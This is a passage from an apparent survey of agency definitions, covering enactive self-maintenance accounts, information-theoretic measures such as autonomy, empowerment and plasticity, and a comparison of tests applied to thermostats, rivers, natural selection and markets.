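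The last row applies to fewer cases than it appears to. *Escherichia coli* also swims towards some sugars that it can't digest, because its receptors respond to the molecule whether or not it benefits the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify useful behaviour whose mechanism works independently of the rest of the organism, such as a reflex. If such behaviour isn't agency, then neither is much of ordinary bacterial swimming.

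### Closure, viability and the glider

*Defining Agency* sets two formal conditions for agency. First, the system must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. Second, the system must change the constraints on its interaction with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of those processes.

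Writers in this tradition call this fragility precariousness. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes systemic, processual and thermodynamic precariousness. A system can be systemically precarious only if it emerges from some underlying material and can break down into that material again.

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio defined mutual dependence more precisely in 2015. They define a constraint as something that affects a process without being used up over the relevant period, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. A set of constraints is closed if each depends on another in the set for its production or maintenance and helps to produce or maintain another. In a cell, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the materials from which the cell makes more enzymes.

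Another formal tool is the viability set, the set of states in which a system persists. Modellers usually impose it from outside, for example by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen level. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) instead derive the set from the organisation of the system itself. They study a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are either on or off. They describe the glider as a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links between them, and use the network to work out which surroundings it can survive. There are about 144 quadrillion possible arrangements of a glider and the two rings of cells around it, and a glider remains after the next step in only 0.13% of them.

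Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, tested every possible arrangement of the 24 cells next to a glider, nearly 17 million. A glider alternates between two shapes, and 99.57% of the arrangements are fatal to one and 99.87% to the other. The survivable ones fall into six classes according to how they change the glider, for example by turning it. Beer concludes that a glider's organisation determines which surroundings are good or bad for it, without anyone having to assign it a goal.

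Beer also doubts that adaptivity has to be a separate requirement. A disturbance that only reorients the glider when it has one shape destroys it when it has the other, so each change it survives affects what it can survive next. But this is a weak kind of adaptivity, because the glider's reactions don't seem to steer it away from danger. Beer and colleagues find that the glider can't sense the outer cells that help determine whether it is close to destruction. They don't take this to rule out adaptivity, since a system can respond usefully to a stand-in for the danger. They also acknowledge that their viability set partly depends on the observer, because they count a glider as destroyed after any disruption, and the set would change if they let it re-form.

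### Chess programs, robots and flames

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system is not a model of agency if it only meets standards imposed from outside, such as a function it is given to optimise. They require an agent to benefit or suffer from what it does in a way that matters for its continued activity.

A chess program fails this requirement because its programmers chose winning as the goal and it runs just as well after a loss. It also fails individuality, because people decide which files make up the program. The same reasoning applies to a language model, whose weights stay intact on a disk whether or not anyone runs it. A trained robot does better on asymmetry, since it controls its own motors, but its parts don't produce one another and its designers chose what counts as good performance. Rewards during training do change the robot's policy, but they are set from outside,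 and the definition excludes externally fixed functions. Present AI systems therefore generally lack this kind of agency, however well they pursue goals.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock is harder to exclude. It would stop driving if it didn't charge, and it would stop charging if it didn't drive to the dock. This loop seems to fit the formal definition, read literally. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that regulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a subsystem that follows a fixed rule, a requirement they consider implicit in the definition. The cleaner's low-battery rule fails that requirement, but the receptors of *E. coli* might fail it too.

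Flames and hurricanes are hard cases for the opposite reason, because nobody designed them and they sustain themselves. A candle flame melts wax, the wax feeds the flame, and both processes stop if either does. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) uses hurricanes to show that a constant flow of matter and energy through an organised structure isn't enough for agency. On the 2009 definition, a flame arguably has individuality, and even normativity, since it can go out. But it fails the requirement of adaptive modulation. When the wax runs low, the flame shrinks and does nothing to find more, whereas the bacterium changes how it swims when sugar becomes scarce. Excluding the flame on this ground requires reading "adaptive" strictly, because by melting wax the flame does change its own fuel supply in a way that keeps it burning.

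### A model of a system that changes its goals

The 2009 definition requires an agent to have its own goals but doesn't give a mechanism by which it acquires new ones. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* proposes one. The model has a lower level of physical quantities $x$, such as the connection strengths of neural networks, and a higher level with a list $c$ of equations that the networks' functions should satisfy. One equation might require two functions to give the same result in either order. Leaving out the variables for the body and the environment, the model is

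$$x_{t+1}=p\big(x_t,\varepsilon(c_t)\big)\qquad c_{T+1}=P(c_T)$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the functions are from satisfying the equations. Feedback adjusts $x$ to reduce this error, while $c$ changes by a law of its own, so the system switches goals without an outside trigger.

The paper argues that the model meets all three of the 2009 conditions. However, it sets aside how a system produces its own boundary and concedes that the origin of "meaningful" goals is still unclear. A program could therefore qualify as an agent even if its survival never depended on reaching its goals, which removes the main reason for excluding chess programs.

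The claim that there are two independent laws is also doubtful, because a single law covers everything if we count the memory that stores $c$ among the physical variables. Under the paper's definition, the higher level then has no causal influence.

### Life, self-sacrifice and self-preserving software

Critics can object that these conditions define life rather than agency. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that a living cell undergoing passive osmosis is not an agent, and that an agent need not be alive. The self-sustaining network could, for instance, consist of habits that create occasions to exercise one another and would fade without use. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends the account from the simplest protocells to human autonomy. The reply works in principle, but in 2009 Barandiaran and colleagues called the search for such autonomy in behaviour and brain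 dynamics "almost unexplored", and the only agent in their table is a living thing.

Self-sacrifice is another difficulty, because a hunger striker acts against the body's needs. The definition can allow for this, since an action only has to help maintain some of the processes that make up the agent, and the striker may be preserving commitments while harming metabolism. Suicide is harder to explain because it ends all the processes. Barandiaran and colleagues allow an agent to act to relieve a tension that doesn't threaten its existence, but they expect this to prevent more direct threats, which suicide does not do. If expressing an existing habit were enough, almost nothing would fail the test. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett also finds this tradition's definitions of value and norms problematically ambiguous.

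Software that preserves itself would make the verdict about AI harder to defend. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a software agent with its own cryptographic identity on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. It compares the agent with the 2009 conditions, but treats normativity only as the economic precondition that a certain quantity stays above zero.

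A program that has to earn the money for its own computing, and stops when it can't pay, has something to lose. A defender of the 2009 definition can answer that other people make its hardware, and that a stopped program doesn't decay and can resume unchanged years later. Some bacterial spores also survive for years without activity, so the second point is weaker than it seems. The first is stronger, though no organism makes everything it depends on. If the program also repaired and replaced its own machines, it would be hard to deny that it met the conditions. Being software doesn't in itself rule this out, since Beer's model of self-production is a pattern in a cellular automaton.

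### Whether agency explains anything in biology

Biologists disagree about whether they need the concept of agency. As Quanta Magazine reports, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued in 2025 that biological agency is "a concept without a research program". They object that explaining an organism's behaviour by "its agency" is circular, and that the useful parts of the idea are already familiar. The philosopher Samir Okasha similarly suspects that "agency" is often a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that her account involves only physical processes, makes a testable claim, and helps to fill gaps left by explanations centred on genes. Henry Potter, who works on a naturalistic theory of agency, thinks the best way forward is to develop empirical indicators of its different dimensions.

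Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* gives an example of what goals can explain. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle does, and would have turned right if the gazelle had. An amoeba hunting single-celled paramecia shows a similar pattern, although it works by entirely different mechanisms. A single explanation in terms of a goal covers both cases, which a description of either mechanism can't do.

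Fulda argues that accounts based on closure of constraints identify what an agent physically consists of, but leave agency with nothing to explain, because the physical causes already explain what the system does. A rival approach defines agency by patterns of behaviour but does not explain what produces them. Fulda proposes identifying agents by their behaviour, then using closure to explain how a physical system can behave that way.

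The cheetah example is stronger evidence that goals explain behaviour than that self-maintenance does. A guided missile also turns when its target does, and Fulda accepts that the missile is purposive, though its designers supplied the purpose. To show that self-maintenance helps explain behaviour, biologists would need cases where it predicts something the goal alone doesn't, such as an exhausted cheetah giving up the chase.

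## Information-theoretic measures of individuality, autonomy and control

A self-maintaining system needs some independence from its surroundings and some control over them. Several researchers measure independence and control using only the probabilities with which a system and its environment move from one state to the next. Their measures apply to anything that has states, whether or not it produces its own parts.

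### Clocks and copiers

In *Autonomy* (2008), Nils Bertschinger and colleagues measure how much a system's present state reveals about its next state to an observer who already knows the history of the environment:

$$A=I(S_{t+1};S_t\mid E_t,E_{t-1},\dots)=H(S_{t+1}\mid E_t,\dots)-H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,E_t,\dots)$$

Here $S$ is the system's state, $E$ is the environment's state, $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information. A lamp that copies a signal a moment later scores zero, because the signal alone determines the lamp's next state.

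A clock scores much higher. Suppose it has only an hour hand and hangs in a sealed room where nothing else shows the time. An observer who sees only the rest of the room has $\log_2 12$, or 3.58 bits, of uncertainty about the clock's next state. Someone who also sees the present hour has none, so the clock's autonomy is 3.58 bits. A stopped clock gets the same score if the observer doesn't know when it stopped, since its present position also determines its next one. In *Autonomy*, a short report on the same work, Bertschinger (2009) notes a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

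The formula works well when the system can't affect its environment. But if the clock strikes the hour, an observer who remembers the last strike can predict the clock without looking at it, so the score drops to zero even though the clock made the sound. For a system that fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues ignore the environment and use $A^*=I(S_{t+1};S_t)$, which returns the striking clock's score to 3.58 bits.

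But $A^*$ is also 3.58 bits for a clock that doesn't keep time itself and instead sets its hand by an hourly radio signal. Someone with only a record of sounds and hours can't distinguish the two clocks, but an experimenter can by moving each clock's hand. The striking clock will carry on from the new hour, while the radio clock will jump back. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of autonomy for cases like this, but calculating it requires knowing how the system and its environment interact.

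### Carrying information into the future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use the same quantities to look for individuals, which they regard as groupings that carry information from the past into the future. They imagine visitors to another planet who want to identify its individuals with hardly any idea of what life there looks like. The 2020 version of *The information theory of individuality* distinguishes three quantities:

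- Organismal individuality, $A^*=I(S_{n+1};S_n)$, is how well the system's present state predicts its next one. It should be high for organisms that carry a lot of information about their surroundings inside them.
- Colonial individuality, $A=I(S_{n+1};S_n\mid E_n)$, is what the system's state adds for someone who knows the present state of the environment. It should be high for microbes and colonies that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.
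- Environmental determination, $nC=I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)$, is what the environment adds for someone who knows the system's state. It should be high when the environment drives the system.

Four lamps show how these quantities come apart. Each lamp is on half the time, and the scores are in bits.

| Lamp | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches itself on and off in turn | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies a random signal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
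| Copies a signal that goes on and off in turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes when someone presses a button, which happens at random half the time | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lamp that copies a regular signal gets the full score for organismal individuality ($A^*$), because the signal is so regular that the lamp's present state predicts its next one. The shadow on a sundial would get the same kind of score for following the sun. Krakauer and colleagues interpret a high $A^*$ with a low $A$ as a sign that a system has adapted to its environment, but the lamp only follows the signal.

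For the lamp with a button, neither the lamp's state nor the button alone predicts the next state, but together they determine it. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases nobody can attribute the result to the system or the environment separately. The lamp still gets the highest colonial score possible for a two-state system.

Krakauer and colleagues find an individual's boundary by adding variables to a candidate for as long as its autonomy keeps rising. Neither $A$ nor $A^*$ can fall as the candidate grows, so this rule can include too much. For example, it would merge two unconnected clocks, because together they have an $A^*$ of 7.17 bits, twice the score of one clock. Requiring $nC$ to fall at the same time prevents this. Neither clock influences the other, so $nC$ starts at zero and cannot fall.

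*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to groups of species in a model ecosystem. It uses a stricter rule, under which any addition to an individual must make its future harder to predict. $A^*$ can't be used with this rule without some adjustment, because it never falls when something is added.

These measures also need probabilities, and therefore a range of possible histories. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) instead uses the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern, which is defined even for a single pattern in a cellular automaton. Two exact copies contain the same information, so their contents cannot show that they are separate. The paper therefore uses interventions to tell them apart.

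### What a system could do

Autonomy and individuality depend on what a system actually does, whereas empowerment depends on what it could do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define it as the capacity of the channel from a system's actions to its later observations. For $n$ actions $A_1,\dots,A_n$ followed by an observation $O_n$, this is

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;O_n)$$

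where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If there is no noise, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of different observations that the actions can produce.

A mouse on an open grid can see where it is, and at each step it can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. These five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment over one step is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. In a corridor, two of the moves run into walls and leave the mouse where it is, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. At a dead end it can reach two squares, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Over two steps on the open grid, the mouse has 25 sequences of actions, but they lead to only 13 squares, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits instead of 4.64.

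Noise reduces empowerment. The mouse on the ice slips the opposite way a quarter of the time, so it has only 0.19 bits of empowerment. If it always slipped the opposite way, it would have a full bit, because its choice would again determine where it ended up.

Empowerment also depends on the system's sensors. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is. Moving the box then adds nothing to the robot's empowerment.

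Empowerment does not depend on how the system actually chooses its actions, because the formula takes a maximum. On the open grid, a mouse that always goes left has the same empowerment, 2.32 bits, as one that explores. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which a person can react to what they see along the way. It stresses that the maximum scores the person's situation rather than modelling what they will do, and that the formula contains no goal.

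Autonomy and empowerment can therefore give opposite results. The clock in the sealed room has no sensors, so its empowerment is zero despite its 3.58 bits of autonomy. A toy car that obeys five radio commands on the grid, and has a sensor for its position, has an empowerment of 2.32 bits. Its autonomy is zero if its state is the setting of its motors, because the commands determine that setting. (If its position is also part of its state, it gains some autonomy, since where it goes next depends on where it is now.)

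### Plasticity and the thermostat's room

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure influence in the other direction. Plasticity is the amount of information that flows from a system's observations to its actions:

$$\mathfrak{P}=\max_{e}\ I(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d})$$

The maximum is over a chosen set of environments $e$. The arrow stands for directed information, which includes only what earlier observations add to the prediction of later actions, given everything that came before. The subscripts allow the observations and actions to come from different periods. Plasticity is zero for a system whose actions depend only on how much time has passed, such as a clock, or only on its own past actions. The toy car's plasticity is at most 2.32 bits per command.

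The definition treats a system and its environment symmetrically, so a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. Abel and colleagues also prove that a system's plasticity and empowerment limit each other. Over the same period, their sum can't exceed the smaller of two quantities, the information that the system's observations could carry and the information that its actions could carry.

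A mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light, illustrates the conflict between gaining information and having control. In the first room the light goes on and off at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse gets as much information as possible from the light but has no control over it. In the last room the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the light that it didn't decide itself.

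Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This test would be very easy to pass. A thermostat with a slightly unreliable switch passes in a draughty room, because the temperature affects the switch and the switch affects the temperature. The definition is symmetric, so the room passes too.

The test is also too strict in environments that respond to the system's actions in a completely predictable way, because every system has zero plasticity there. A mouse that learns its way round an unchanging maze would therefore not count as an agent there. Abel and colleagues suggest that measuring the effect of observations on memory, instead of on actions, could solve this problem for systems that can't remember everything.

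### Information that matters for survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to continue existing. A system can also have a lot of information that it doesn't need for this. They find the semantic part by scrambling the correlations between the system and its environment and checking whether the system still maintains itself as well.

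Their measure of how well a system does, its viability, is its negative entropy after some period $\tau$. The value of the information is the difference that complete scrambling makes:

$$\Delta V=H\big(X_\tau^{\text{scrambled}}\big)-H\big(X_\tau\big)$$

The value is close to zero for rocks, because swapping them between fields makes them crumble no faster over the next year. It is also low for hurricanes, which persist about as well over the next hour after a move to another stretch of warm ocean. It is higher for birds that have hidden food, which do much worse in an unfamiliar forest because they no longer know where the food is.

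To find the amount of semantic information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the most drastic scrambling that leaves viability unchanged, and count the bits that remain. In their worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row. A simulated forager starts in the middle, knows where the food is, and can eat it from one place away. It has $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food. But it can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them. What matters is whether the food is at the left end (probability 0.2), at the right end (0.2) or somewhere in between (0.6). This comes to

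$$-2(0.2\log_2 0.2)-0.6\log_2 0.6=1.37\text{ bits}$$

so about 60% of the information is meaningful.

The amount of semantic information alone doesn't show that the system uses its information well. A bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer without that information, so the information has negative value even though the amount of semantic information is positive.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function, though they argue that survival is a precondition for almost any other goal. Negative entropy is also a crude measure of survival. They point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could score well without remaining the same kind of thing. To find agents automatically, they propose searching for the boundaries and timescales that give the most semantic information. Such a search would probably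 miss a chess program, which keeps running whether or not it has accurate information about the board.

### Evolved automata

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, tested many of these measures on small neural networks whose workings are fully known. Each network had four or five sensors, three motor units and up to four hidden units, all either on or off. The networks evolved by mutation and selection to follow a winding path on which symbols marked the turns.

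In the simplest condition, one symbol always meant left and the other always meant right. In a harder condition, the meanings of the two symbols changed at random between trials, so a network had to determine which was which and store the result. The hardest condition used four symbols with random meanings. Albantakis ran 50 simulations of evolution in each condition and took one network from each simulation. All 50 networks completed every path in the simplest condition, compared with 31 in the harder condition and 16 in the hardest. Two of those 16 did so without reading the symbols.

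Autonomy, calculated from the last four sensor readings, was close to 0 bits in the simplest condition and about 1 bit in the other two. That bit probably records which symbol means left. The score hardly varied between networks in the same condition, so it reflected the task rather than how a particular network solved it.

A causal version, which puts the network into all its possible states instead of only those it visits, varied a good deal within each condition. The share of motor outputs that the hidden units caused also varied a good deal within each condition, and it didn't correlate with any other measure of autonomy. Integrated information, the central quantity in Tononi's theory, was zero for every network without loops between different units, although some of these networks completed every path.

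Albantakis concludes that autonomy depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so two systems that behave alike can differ greatly in autonomy. Someone who follows Dennett could instead conclude that a measure isn't measuring agency if it varies between systems with the same behaviour. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* also points out that reinforcement learners with the same performance can differ in how much they react to the current state of their environment.

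The one bit of autonomy might also disappear if the calculation included more of the past, because the network learned the symbols' meaning from its sensors. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise. A deterministic network that always started in the same state would score zero, however much it had learned. The clock in the sealed room would keep its 3.58 bits, because its hour didn't come from its surroundings. Albantakis therefore thinks it is a mistake to discount memory altogether.

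The automata consist of fixed units, whereas an organism moves about and replaces its matter. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani therefore designed their integrated patterns so that a pattern can occupy different variables at different times. A pattern is integrated if, for every way of dividing it into parts, it is more probable than it would be if those parts were independent. Suppose a cell starts out black or white with equal probability and never changes. The pattern "black now and black next" has a probability of 1/2, but two independent parts would give 1/4, so the pattern is integrated by $\log_2(0.5/0.25)$, or 1 bit. A permanent stain would also be integrated, so integration alone isn't enough for agency.

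### Rules that change with use

Brett Kagan and colleagues, in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems by how they turn an input $I_t$ into an output $R_t$. Leaving out noise, their three classes are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Class I:}\quad & R_t=\alpha_t I_t\\ \text{Class II:}\quad & R_t=\mathcal T[I_t]\\ \text{Class III:}\quad & R_t=\mathcal T_t[I_t],\quad \mathcal T_{t+1}=\mathcal G(\mathcal T_t,R_t)\end{aligned}$$

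A Class I system only scales its input, by a factor $\alpha_t$ that doesn't depend on the input. A Class II system transforms its input by a fixed rule $\mathcal T$ and can have a memory. In a Class III system, the outputs also change the rule. Only Class III systems can be agents on this account.

The simulations covered one system of each class. The Class II example was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages. Plotted against a regularly varying input, its output traced the same loop repeatedly, which is a sign of memory. The Class III example added a mechanism that slowly adjusts how strongly the memristor responds, depending on its recent activity, and its loop drifted over time.

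The simulated thermostat, their Class I example, is less convincing. A timer switches it between two settings regardless of the input, so it lacks the temperature feedback that makes a thermostat a disputed case. The adaptive memristor confirms that Class III is a weak condition. It adjusts its own sensitivity towards preset levels, as many simple devices do, and Kagan and colleagues don't claim it is an agent.

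### Influence without a goal

None of the formulas for autonomy, individuality, empowerment or plasticity contains a goal. These measures, like the mutual information they are built from, can't distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that avoids it. Semantic information does involve a goal, but that goal is always survival, so the measure can't reveal any other.

Some of the measures may still describe preconditions of agency. A system that can't respond to its observations can't adapt its behaviour to its circumstances, and one that can't affect anything can't achieve a goal. Plasticity and empowerment are therefore plausible requirements for acting on a goal, if the observer considers a wide enough range of environments and policies. They aren't requirements for having a goal, because a completely paralysed person may have no empowerment and still want things.

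Autonomy, as Bertschinger and colleagues define it, is a much less plausible requirement for agency. In the simplest condition, all 50 of Albantakis's networks followed their paths to the end, with autonomy scores close to zero.

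## One set of cases put through every test

The published work on each family of tests tends to use different examples, so it is hard to tell where the tests disagree. Applying every test to the same cases makes the disagreements clearer. Five useful cases are a thermostat, a bottle cap, a river, natural selection and a market. An adult human serves as a control, since a test that didn't count one as an agent would be of little use.

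The table uses one test from each family. "Agent or device" is the posterior of Orseau and colleagues, "causal" is the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, and "optimizing system" is Flint's definition. "Self-maintenance" refers to the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009. "Two-way influence" is the suggestion in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that a system is an agent if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. MEG is measured in nats per decision. Approximate Markov blankets count as Markov blankets. P marks a verdict that the test's own authors published, D marks one derived from their definitions, and U marks a case where the test gives no verdict until someone makes further choices.

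| Case | Agent or device | Causal | MEG | Optimizing system | Markov blanket | Self-maintenance | Two-way influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline (P) | No alone, yes with its designers (P) | 0.69 (D) | Yes, with its room (D) | Yes (D) | No (D) | Yes (D) |
| Bottle cap | 0.5 (D) | No alone, yes with its designers (D) | 0 (D) | No (P) | Yes (D) | No (D) | No (D) |
| River | Device (D) | No (D) | U | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | No (D) | Yes (D) |
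| Natural selection | U | U | U | Yes (D) | U | No (D) | U |
| Market (one price) | Borderline (D) | No, but its sellers are agents (D) | 0.69 (D) | Yes (D) | U | U | Yes (D) |
| Adult human | Agent (D) | Yes (P) | Above 0 (D) | Yes, with the economy (P) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) |

### The thermostat

Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, place the thermostat "on the knife edge". It can be described as a device, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or as an agent, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The two descriptions are about equally short and predict the same behaviour, so more data can't favour either one, and the posterior probability of "agent" depends only on the prior weights. Suppose each weight halves for every extra bit of description. If both descriptions take 20 bits, the probability is 0.5. If the agent description takes 21 bits instead,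 it falls to 1/3, and a change of programming language could easily shift the lengths by more than one bit.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalises devices for slow computation. They worry that everything might then look like an agent, and suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. If each description takes 20 bits, the odds would be about a million to one in favour of "device". The thermostat is therefore borderline under only some of the priors they propose.

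To calculate the MEG, suppose the room is equally likely to be too cold or too hot, the thermostat turns a heater on or off, and the goal is to bring the temperature closer to the setting. The thermostat makes the right move every time, so it scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options and the same score as the mouse that always finds the cheese. A thermostat that is wrong one time in ten scores 0.37. One with its switch stuck on scores 0, because it is right only half the time. In a room that is always cold, however, the thermostat with the stuck switch also scores the full 0.69.

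In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent on their account. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. But a thermostat would count as an agent without its designers if it had a few lines of code that checked whether the room got warmer after the heater came on, and reversed its rule if not.

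*The ground of optimization* mentions a heat regulator that keeps a house within a desired range of temperatures. Flint concedes that any such system eventually runs down, and suggests either assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit. Given either one, the house, heater and thermostat form an optimizing system, because the temperature returns to the setting after someone opens and closes a window. Turning a dial from 20 to 18 degrees gives the system a new target, so by Flint's standard of retargetability the thermostat is closer to agency than a tree is. If the unheated house were close enough to the setting one-eighth of the time, a thermostat that always kept it there would have 3 bits of optimization power.

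The thermostat fails the self-maintenance conditions because its parts don't produce one another and because it works just as well after the house freezes overnight.

### The bottle cap

A bottle cap, like the rock in the pipe, can do only one thing, so the agent-or-device posterior stays at 0.5 and the MEG is 0. For both objects, these results change if the tester treats size as the output.

If someone widens the neck of the bottle, the cap does not grow, although the manufacturer would start making larger caps. The cap therefore gets the same result as the thermostat on the causal test. It has no plasticity, because nothing it encounters changes what it does. The Markov blanket test is the only one the cap clearly passes on its own, since its outer layer separates its interior from its surroundings. At a larger scale, the cap is part of the boundary between the water and the air.

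### The river

Rain that falls almost anywhere in a river's catchment area ends up at the river's mouth, even if someone digs a ditch or moves a boulder. The river is therefore an optimizing system, like the ball in the valley. The target has to be small compared with the range of starting points, as the river's mouth is. "Somewhere in the sea" would be too large a target, because a drop of water can be in far more places in the sea than on land. Flint excludes the universe as a whole for the same reason. It tends towards disorder, but nearly all of its possible states are disordered anyway.

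Most river systems lead to the sea, but a surprisingly large minority drain inland, according to an account of river formation from the University of Kentucky. A desire to reach the sea would therefore describe rivers poorly. "Water flows down the steepest slope" covers both kinds, so the test of Orseau and colleagues would favour a device description, as it does for a falling stone. The MEG depends on the goal. If water always takes the steeper channel at a fork, whichever side that is on, its MEG for taking the steeper channel is 0.69 nats, the same as the thermostat's. Its MEG for reaching the sea is zero if both channels lead there, because the route then makes no difference.

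To test whether the river adapts for the sake of the outcome, suppose the left channel is steeper and leads to the sea, but a landslide blocks it 50 km downstream. An agent that knew about the landslide and was trying to reach the sea would take the right channel. The river keeps flowing left and forms a lake behind the landslide. It switches channels only if the lake reaches the fork, and in a dry climate the water may evaporate first. The river responds to the slope at the fork, not to where the channel leads. As with the ball in the bowl, a tester who left the slope out of the graph might still label the route a decision.

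The river comes closer than the thermostat to maintaining itself. According to the University of Kentucky's account, concentrated flow is more efficient than a thin sheet of water, and erosion reinforces the paths the water takes, making water more likely to use them again. The flow and the channel therefore maintain each other. The river passes the test of two-way influence for the same reason, since its route and the terrain affect each other. But a river does nothing to find more water in a drought, so it fails the requirement of adaptive modulation, as a candle flame does.

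### Natural selection

The gene variant that causes sickle-cell disease also protects people with a single copy against malaria. Suppose that, in a region with malaria, people without the variant have on average a fraction $s$ fewer surviving children than people with one copy, and people with two copies have a fraction $t$ fewer. Other things being equal, the variant's frequency moves towards

$$\hat q=\frac{s}{s+t}$$

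If $s$ is 0.1 and $t$ is 0.9, this is 10%. The frequency approaches 10% from any starting point at which both variants exist, and returns to it after a disturbance, so the population is an optimizing system. If malaria disappears, $s$ falls to zero and the sickle-cell variant gradually dies out.

The population has then adapted to a change in what its traits lead to. It isn't obvious, though, what the actions of natural selection are. One option is to treat the population's traits as the actions and the number of surviving offspring as the goal. An experimenter could then test whether a laboratory population adapts for the sake of offspring by choosing each generation's parents at random. Traits would no longer affect reproduction, so the population would change only by chance. With these variables, natural selection passes the causal test, which fits Everitt's view of a spinal reflex as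 the result of a decision by evolution. clem, a researcher who works on the alignment of complex systems, likewise suggests that selection pressures could count as "as-if agents" over evolutionary timescales.

But natural selection fails the test if the tester treats mutations as the actions, because mutations don't become more useful when the environment changes. The tester also has to choose what counts as an action when measuring MEG. Suppose two variants compete in small isolated populations, each is the better one in half of the environments, and the better one takes over 80% of the time. The MEG for producing offspring is then 0.19 nats, the same as for the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time.

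Natural selection isn't an individual that maintains itself, whichever variables the tester chooses. Flint makes the related point that natural selection may explain how a tree's seed came to exist, but it isn't a physical part of the plot where the tree grows and doesn't drive the tree's growth.

### The market

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats evolution and markets as backstops, or sources of ground truth, for other optimization processes. For example, a firm can plan its own production, but it eventually learns from the market whether the plan was good.

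A single market price works much like a thermostat. It rises when goods are scarce and falls when there is a glut, which brings supply and demand back towards balance. "Raise the price when goods run short" is about as short a description as "keep supply and demand in balance". A price that always moves in the right direction has an MEG of 0.69 nats per change. The market is an optimizing system as long as no bubble drives the price away from balance.

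But nobody in the market has to aim at balancing supply and demand. If ration cards fixed how much everyone buys, the price could no longer affect a shortage, but competing sellers would still raise their prices because each would earn more that way. Under the causal test, the price is therefore not a decision that serves to balance supply and demand, since it responds to the shortage even when it can't reduce it. If the graph instead contains each seller's price and profit, the sellers are agents, like the profit-maximising firm in Kenton and colleagues' example. Kenton expects that a model with agents will still have agents after its variables are merged, though perhaps not the same number. He has no results on this yet, and the market seems to be an exception.

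John Wentworth and Nate Soares, who both work on AI alignment, disagree about whether a market as a whole can be an agent. Soares reconstructs their argument in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth accepts that outsiders usually can't drain a market's resources through a series of trades, as they could with something with circular preferences. But he argues that markets have no fixed preferences over goods and often pass up guaranteed gains.

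The dialogue illustrates this with Alice, who cares more about peppers, and Bob, who cares more about mushrooms. Its numbers mistakenly swap the ratios of peppers to mushrooms that the two would hold at the quoted price, but a simpler example works. Suppose they own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms in total, and an outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom. The trade goes ahead if Alice owns nearly everything, but not if Bob does. The totals are the same in both cases, so the market can't have a fixed preference between peppers and mushrooms.

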